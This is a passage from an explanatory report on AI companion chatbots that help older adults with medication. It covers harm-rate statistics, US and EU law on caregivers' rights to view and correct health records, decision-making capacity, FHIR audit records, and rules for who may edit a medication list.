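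The FDA chooses not to enforce its device rules for many functions that it considers low-risk, so a companion that mentions medication doesn't necessarily need the agency's approval. A plain reminder is much easier to defend as low-risk than advice about combining two drugs, which gives developers a reason to describe their products narrowly. OpenAI states that its health feature is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and *AI-Care* is limited to coordination and reminders. These limits matter for regulation, but Margaret will ask about her knee whatever the product description says, and she may act on the reply.

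### Why nobody can give a harm rate

Home deployments show what people ask, when they stop answering and how much work falls on their relatives. One revealed that a care partner took an alert as proof that her husband had taken his tablets, which a laboratory test would not have shown. But the reported results of these deployments don't include how often a companion's answer about medicines led to harm.

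The trials are too small to show that harm is rare, even if researchers had looked for it. Suppose they had checked all 844 interactions with MATCHA and found no harmful answer. If $n$ independent answers include no harmful one, the highest harm rate $p$ that is still compatible with this at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 844 interactions, this gives an upper limit of about 0.36%, or one in 280. At that rate, someone who asks three medication questions a day could receive nearly four harmful answers a year. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 answers without a harmful one, which 100 homes would produce in 100 days at three questions each a day. They would need more in practice because answers to the same person from the same medication list aren't independent, and a blood thinner missing from that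 list can make answers wrong for a whole month.

A trial that counts injuries needs far more people than one that checks answers. If a companion's bad advice led every user on a blood thinner to take ibuprofen for ten days a year, it would cause about one extra bleeding episode a year per 1,600 such users, at the rates Schmidt found. A trial with seven pairs would almost certainly record none, and one with 1,000 could easily record none either.

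A company with millions of users has enough conversations, but the logs don't show what happened to users' health afterwards. If Margaret takes ibuprofen on Monday and goes to hospital with a bleed on Friday, the log may end with her thanking the companion. Nobody would link the bleed to the ibuprofen without her hospital records, and even then the ibuprofen might not have caused it.

Researchers could measure dangerous answers much sooner than injuries. A pharmacist could visit each home, list what the person actually takes, and check a random sample of the companion's answers against the list. The review would have to include cases where the companion stayed silent or gave only general advice, because a reviewer looking only for wrong statements would miss an omitted warning about apixaban.

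## Law, standards and surveys on caregivers' rights to view, edit and audit

If a pharmacist visited Margaret and found a mistake in her companion's medication list, somebody would have to correct it. Ruth seems the obvious person, since she already handles questions about her mother's medicines. But putting Ruth "in charge of the list" could give her any of five powers:

| Power | What Ruth could do | What could go wrong |
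|---|---|---|
| View | See that the list includes apixaban | She also sees a drug her mother would rather keep private |
| Add a note | Write "the clinic rang about apixaban on Friday" | Nobody reads it |
| Propose a change | Ask someone to take apixaban off the list | Nobody decides before the next dose |
| Change what the companion uses | Take apixaban off the list herself | A mistake affects the very next answer |
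| Read the audit log | See who viewed or changed the list, and when | She learns what her mother asks about at night |

A neighbour who collects the prescriptions needs only the right to view. A son who lives abroad might be able to read the log but not change anything. That would be useful because if only Ruth reads the log, nobody else will notice her mistakes.

### Two copies of one list

As with the list in ChatGPT, removing apixaban from the companion's list does not change Margaret's clinical record. If she goes to hospital that night, the doctors will still find an active prescription for a blood thinner. The companion receives a correction to the clinical record only when it next copies the list from that record.

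The companion also needs a rule for what happens the next time it copies the clinic's list. If the clinic's list overwrites the companion's, Ruth's deletion disappears overnight, and she has to repeat it every day until the clinic updates its record. If her deletion takes priority, the companion may ignore a later restart. For example, if the doctor stops apixaban on 1 October and prescribes it again on 20 October, a rule that hides apixaban because Ruth removed it would also hide the new prescription.

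Developers can avoid this by attaching the deletion to one prescription, so that a new prescription for the same drug appears as a new entry. But the doctor might reactivate the old prescription instead of writing another, so any change to the original entry should send Ruth's deletion back to a person for review.

### What US law gives a relative

HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of health records, applies to healthcare providers, insurers and the firms that handle records for them. It gives patients the right to see their records, request amendments and receive an account of certain disclosures.

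According to *Personal Representatives*, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services, these rights extend to someone with legal authority to make healthcare decisions for the patient, such as a court-appointed guardian or the holder of a health care power of attorney. Ruth doesn't acquire them just by being Margaret's daughter. The hospital must treat an authorized person as it would treat the patient, but only within the limits of that person's authority. If Ruth's power of attorney covered only artificial life support, it wouldn't entitle her to her mother's medication list.

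Even without such authority, Ruth may hear about her mother's care, because HIPAA allows providers to share information with relatives who are involved in it. For example, a nurse can phone her about a change to the apixaban. This permission doesn't give Ruth a right to see the full record or have it amended.

Under HIPAA, even the patient can only request an amendment. A provider can refuse if it considers the entry accurate and complete, and the patient can then add a statement of disagreement. In terms of the five powers, HIPAA lets Margaret or her representative view the record, propose a change and sometimes add a note, but not rewrite the doctor's entry.

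The account of disclosures is much narrower than an audit log. It leaves out disclosures for treatment, so Ruth couldn't use it to find out which doctors and pharmacists had looked at the medication list.

A revised HIPAA rule will shorten the wait for records. It takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by the audit office of the US Congress. Most providers have until 19 July 2027 to comply, according to *HHS Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown. They will then have to answer a request for records within 15 calendar days instead of 30, although they can take up to 30 more days if they give written notice. The 15 days include time spent checking a representative's authority. Margaret takes 30 doses of apixaban in 15 days, so a formal request is a poor way to keep a companion's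 medication list current.

The same rule covers copies that a patient wants sent to a "personal health application". The definition, quoted in National Law Review's *HHS Finalizes Long-Awaited HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*, requires that a person use the application to access their own health information, and that the information be managed, shared and controlled by them or primarily for them. It excludes applications in which this is done "primarily for another person". A companion that Margaret talks to, with Ruth managing the settings for her, seems to qualify. A dashboard that exists mainly so that Ruth can monitor her mother might not. HHS declined to give examples of technologies that meet the definition, according to DLA Piper's *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes To Right Of Access* (2026).

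HHS stated that personal health applications are not subject to HIPAA. Once the hospital has sent Margaret's list to a consumer companion, HIPAA no longer gives her or Ruth a right to correct that copy or to find out who has read it. They have to rely on the company's terms and other privacy laws. If the hospital supplied the same companion, HIPAA would normally still apply, since Mayer Brown expects that portals run by or for regulated organisations will generally fall outside the new definition of a personal health application. Two people with identical robots could therefore have different rights over their lists and be unable to tell from talking to the robots.

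### What EU law will add

The European Health Data Space Regulation (official text on EUR-Lex) deals with most of the five powers directly. Every member state must set up a free service that lets patients see their electronic records. A patient must be able to use it to authorise anyone she chooses to see all or part of her record, for a fixed period or indefinitely, and to limit that access to one purpose if she prefers. Margaret could let Ruth see her prescriptions for a year but not her test results. She could do this on paper, which helps people who can't manage a login. Legal representatives, such as guardians, get access under national law.

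Patients and their representatives can also add information, which the service must mark as theirs, but they can't directly alter what a health professional entered. If Ruth added "Mum stopped apixaban on 1 October", the doctor's prescription would stay beside it. She could request a correction online, and whoever is responsible for the record would check the request with a health professional where appropriate.

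The rules on logs are more generous than HIPAA's. Patients can find out who opened their data, when, and which parts, for at least three years after each access. However, this right covers access through the service for health professionals, and the article that creates it doesn't mention relatives who use the proxy service. Margaret might therefore learn that a pharmacist had opened her list but not that Ruth had.

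Another provision lets patients hide parts of their record from health professionals, who can't see that anything is hidden, though they may get access to protect someone's vital interests. If Margaret had hidden her donepezil out of embarrassment, a pharmacist checking the companion's list against her record would see what looked like a complete list without the drug and might tell the companion to remove it.

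The regulation has been in force since March 2025, but according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327*, it applies from 26 March 2027, with parts following on 26 March 2029. The rights described here start in 2029 for patient summaries, prescriptions and dispensing records, and in 2031 for test results and hospital discharge reports. Between 2029 and 2031, a companion could therefore receive Margaret's new prescription through these services without the discharge report that explains it. Care plans are not a separate category, although member states can add categories.

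The restriction on altering entries applies to the health record, not the companion's copy. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Margaret has the right to have inaccurate data about her in that copy corrected. The GDPR doesn't specify whether the companion should rely on what Ruth tells it in the meantime.

### When Margaret can decide for herself

A diagnosis of dementia doesn't by itself end a person's right to make decisions. Capacity means being able to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time it has to be made. The Mental Capacity Act in England and Wales, for example, presumes that adults have capacity and requires it to be assessed separately for each decision.

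An app with a single "has capacity" switch would often be wrong, because capacity depends on the decision and can change over time. Margaret may be able to decide whether Ruth can see her medication list but unable to weigh the risk of a bleed against the risk of a clot. She may also understand a question at ten in the morning but not at seven in the evening, or lose capacity during an infection and regain it afterwards.

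HIPAA generally defers to state and other laws on whether a person may act for someone else, according to HHS's FAQ page *Notice of Privacy Practices*. Some powers of attorney take effect when the patient signs them, while others take effect only after a doctor finds that the patient can't make decisions. A scanned power of attorney in Ruth's account therefore doesn't prove that she can act for the patient today.

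It makes sense to ask Margaret about the five powers early, while she can still choose among them. Her choice can go out of date if she and Ruth fall out, so the companion should store her decision, its date, and when someone should ask her again.

The hardest case is when Margaret withdraws her permission for Ruth to see her conversations. If she says "I don't want Ruth reading my things," she may have made a clear decision, she may have a passing suspicion caused by the illness, or Ruth may be mistreating her. A language model shouldn't try to work out which from the conversation. It could immediately stop sharing Margaret's conversations with Ruth, keep sending urgent medication warnings to someone, and ask a clinician, or another person Margaret chose beforehand, to speak with her.

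### Ruth deletes apixaban

On Friday 9 October 2026, a nurse phones Ruth at work to say that Margaret is having a minor operation on Tuesday, so she should take her last apixaban on Saturday evening and start again on Wednesday. Ruth remembers this as "stop the apixaban". At 16:52 she opens the companion's app and deletes the apixaban entry.

FHIR has three items for keeping track of a change like this. Consent records what the patient has agreed that others may do with her data. Provenance records who made an entry or changed it, and on what basis. AuditEvent records an action on the system, including just looking. In simplified form:

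```
Consent      status: active
             patient: Margaret
             period: 12 March 2026 to 12 March 2027
             permits: Ruth may view and change the medication list
             does not permit: Ruth reading conversations

A Provenance record made at 16:52 on 9 October 2026 shows that Ruth, the daughter, removed the apixaban entry in the companion's list from use. The reason given is "clinic phoned, stop apixaban".

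AuditEvent   action: update
             recorded: 9 October 2026, 16:52
             agent: Ruth, signed in as herself
             entity: apixaban entry in the companion's list
             outcome: success
```

Ruth pressed "delete", but the audit entry lists the action as "update" because the software should hide the apixaban entry and keep its earlier version so that it can be restored.

The change should then trigger alerts to Ruth, the clinic and Margaret. Ruth's alert should state the effect: "The companion will stop warning Margaret about ibuprofen. Is this permanent, or will she start again?" That question might be enough to catch the mistake. The clinic's alert should ask for an answer before the evening dose at eight, and should go to an out-of-hours service if the clinic has closed. Margaret should be told because it is her treatment. The companion could say, "Ruth has told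 me about a change to your blood thinner, and we're checking it with the clinic. Please don't take any ibuprofen."

Suppose the clinic replies at 17:40 that this is a pause. Whoever handles the reply restores the apixaban entry and records a pause from Sunday to Tuesday, with a restart on Wednesday. Each step creates its own Provenance and AuditEvent items, and Ruth's deletion stays in the history. If nobody had noticed the deletion until Monday morning, Margaret could have missed three doses she was due to take. The companion would also have had no reason to mention the restart if nobody had noticed at all.

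Restoring the entry doesn't correct any answers the companion gave between 16:52 and 17:40, so each use of the list by the companion should create an AuditEvent. If the log shows that the companion read the list at 17:15 to answer a question about ibuprofen, someone can phone Margaret and ask what she took.

None of these items enforces anything by itself. A Consent item won't stop Ruth from reading her mother's conversations unless the software checks it first. The Provenance item would contain the same reason even if the clinic had never phoned, so it doesn't prove that the call happened.

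### Shared passwords

The log is also reliable only if people sign in as themselves. Applying for proxy access takes time and sometimes paperwork, so a relative may use the patient's password instead. ChatGPT's connection is meant for the user's own records, so Ruth may be similarly tempted to sign in as her mother.

If Ruth deletes the apixaban using her mother's login, the log will record that Margaret did it. A clinician who reads the log may conclude that a confused patient deleted the drug, and ask the wrong person about it. Ruth also has access to everything else in the account, including messages and conversations that Margaret never meant to share. Margaret can't withdraw only part of that access, and she may not be able to change the password.

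Separate logins solve this only if they are about as easy to set up as sharing a password. A companion chatbot could ask Margaret to approve Ruth's account on the day the family installs the chatbot, when someone is there to explain the choices.

### What older adults are willing to share

*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 adults aged 65 to 80 about how they felt about others seeing their data. Participants first spent three days at home using ARC, a voice assistant built on GPT-4o that leads conversations about mood, memory, exercise and social life. They then rated their comfort with several uses of their data from 1 (very uncomfortable) to 7 (very comfortable).

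They were most comfortable with ARC using the data to personalise its support (average 5.50), followed by ARC sharing it with clinicians (5.28) and with care partners such as relatives and home aides (5.05). The type of data made at least as much difference. Averaged across the three recipients, basic personal details scored 5.89, voice recordings 4.90 and life memories 4.59.

Viranda and colleagues caution against reading these results as evidence that older adults trust AI more than their own families. Average ratings for ARC and care partners differ by less than half a point on a seven-point scale, and every average is on the comfortable side. The order of the questions may also have contributed to the gap, because participants rated sharing with people on the second day and use by ARC on the third, when they knew the assistant better. They also knew that only the research team could see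 their data, so sharing with relatives was hypothetical.

The study differs from Margaret's situation in several ways. None of the seven data types was a medication list, and no participant rated letting a relative change an entry. The researchers did not test people with diagnosed cognitive impairment as a group. Participants reported fairly well-preserved thinking and memory, and nearly nine in ten had already used a chatbot based on a language model. Someone who depends on her daughter for her tablets may feel quite differently about what her daughter can see.

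The study also compared participants' impressions with the logs. Participants mostly agreed that ARC tailored its conversations to their health, preferences and abilities, with average ratings between 3.79 and 3.97 out of 5. Yet its replies were only slightly more similar to a participant's own profile than to other participants' profiles. People apparently can't judge from a conversation how much of their data an assistant has used, which is a good reason to give them a log they can understand.

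Viranda and colleagues recommend giving the assistant, clinicians and care partners separate permissions that users can change later. In their example, a user lets the assistant use sleep data but keeps it out of the summaries for a care partner. A companion chatbot with a medication list would also need separate permissions for editing the list and reading the log.

### Who should be able to change the list

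The best argument for letting Ruth edit is that she often knows about changes first. She has the discharge papers while the clinic's record is still out of date, and if she has to wait to correct it, the chatbot will repeat an error she has already spotted. She also does much of the work, and she has little reason to keep sending corrections if the system ignores them.

But Ruth can mishear a nurse, as she did on Friday. Her brother may think apixaban causes their mother's bruises and take it off the list, and Ruth may put it back. If both could edit the list directly, the companion would follow whoever changed it last. Some relatives also control the people they care for, and an abusive one could use the permissions that let Ruth protect her mother to stop a drug or read the patient's private questions.

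The law leaves some room to restrict caregivers' access. According to HHS, a provider may decline to treat someone as a patient's representative if it reasonably believes that person has abused or neglected the patient, or could endanger them. The EU regulation allows member states to limit what guardians can see when disclosure would go against the interests or will of the person in their care. A companion company that isn't a healthcare provider may have nobody qualified to make that judgement, so it needs a way to block a relative's access quickly and refer the matter to someone who is.

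Three arrangements divide the power to edit in different ways. The comparison rests on reasoning from cases like Ruth's, not on trials:

| Arrangement | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Direct editing by the caregiver | A hospital has just added a drug, and Ruth has the papers | She misheard, or wants her mother off the drug |
| Editing that a pharmacist confirms | Someone wants to remove a drug or change its dose | It is the weekend, or the pharmacy never heard about the change |
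| Joint consent by user and caregiver | The question is who may see or hear something | Margaret agrees to please Ruth, or can't follow the question |

Confirmation prevents wrong edits but delays correct ones. Let $e$ be the share of Ruth's edits that are wrong and $T$ the number of days before someone notices a wrong one. Let $d$ be the number of days the pharmacist takes to respond and $m$ the share of wrong edits the pharmacist misses. If the list was wrong before each correct edit and right before each wrong one, the average number of days with a wrong list per edit is about

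$$\text{direct}=eT,\qquad \text{confirmed}=(1-e)\,d+e\,m\,T$$

Suppose one edit in ten is wrong, a wrong edit lasts 30 days and the pharmacist misses one wrong edit in five. With direct editing, the list is then wrong for an average of 3 days per edit. Review by a pharmacist who takes one day cuts this to 1.5 days, but review that takes four days raises it to 4.2, because the list stays out of date while correct edits wait for approval. These numbers are illustrative, but a slow check may leave the list wrong for longer than no check would.

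The formula also gives every wrong day the same weight, but wrongly removing a blood thinner is more dangerous than wrongly adding one. Removals and additions should therefore have different rules.

When Ruth adds a drug, the companion could use it for warnings immediately but wait for confirmation before telling Margaret to take it. A removal could take effect only after a pharmacist has confirmed it with the prescriber. Joint consent suits deciding who can view the list, hear about conversations or read the log. It can't reliably establish whether a doctor stopped a drug, because Margaret and Ruth could both be mistaken.

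Under these rules, Ruth's deletion on Friday would only have been a proposal, and the companion would have kept its warning about ibuprofen while it waited for the clinic.
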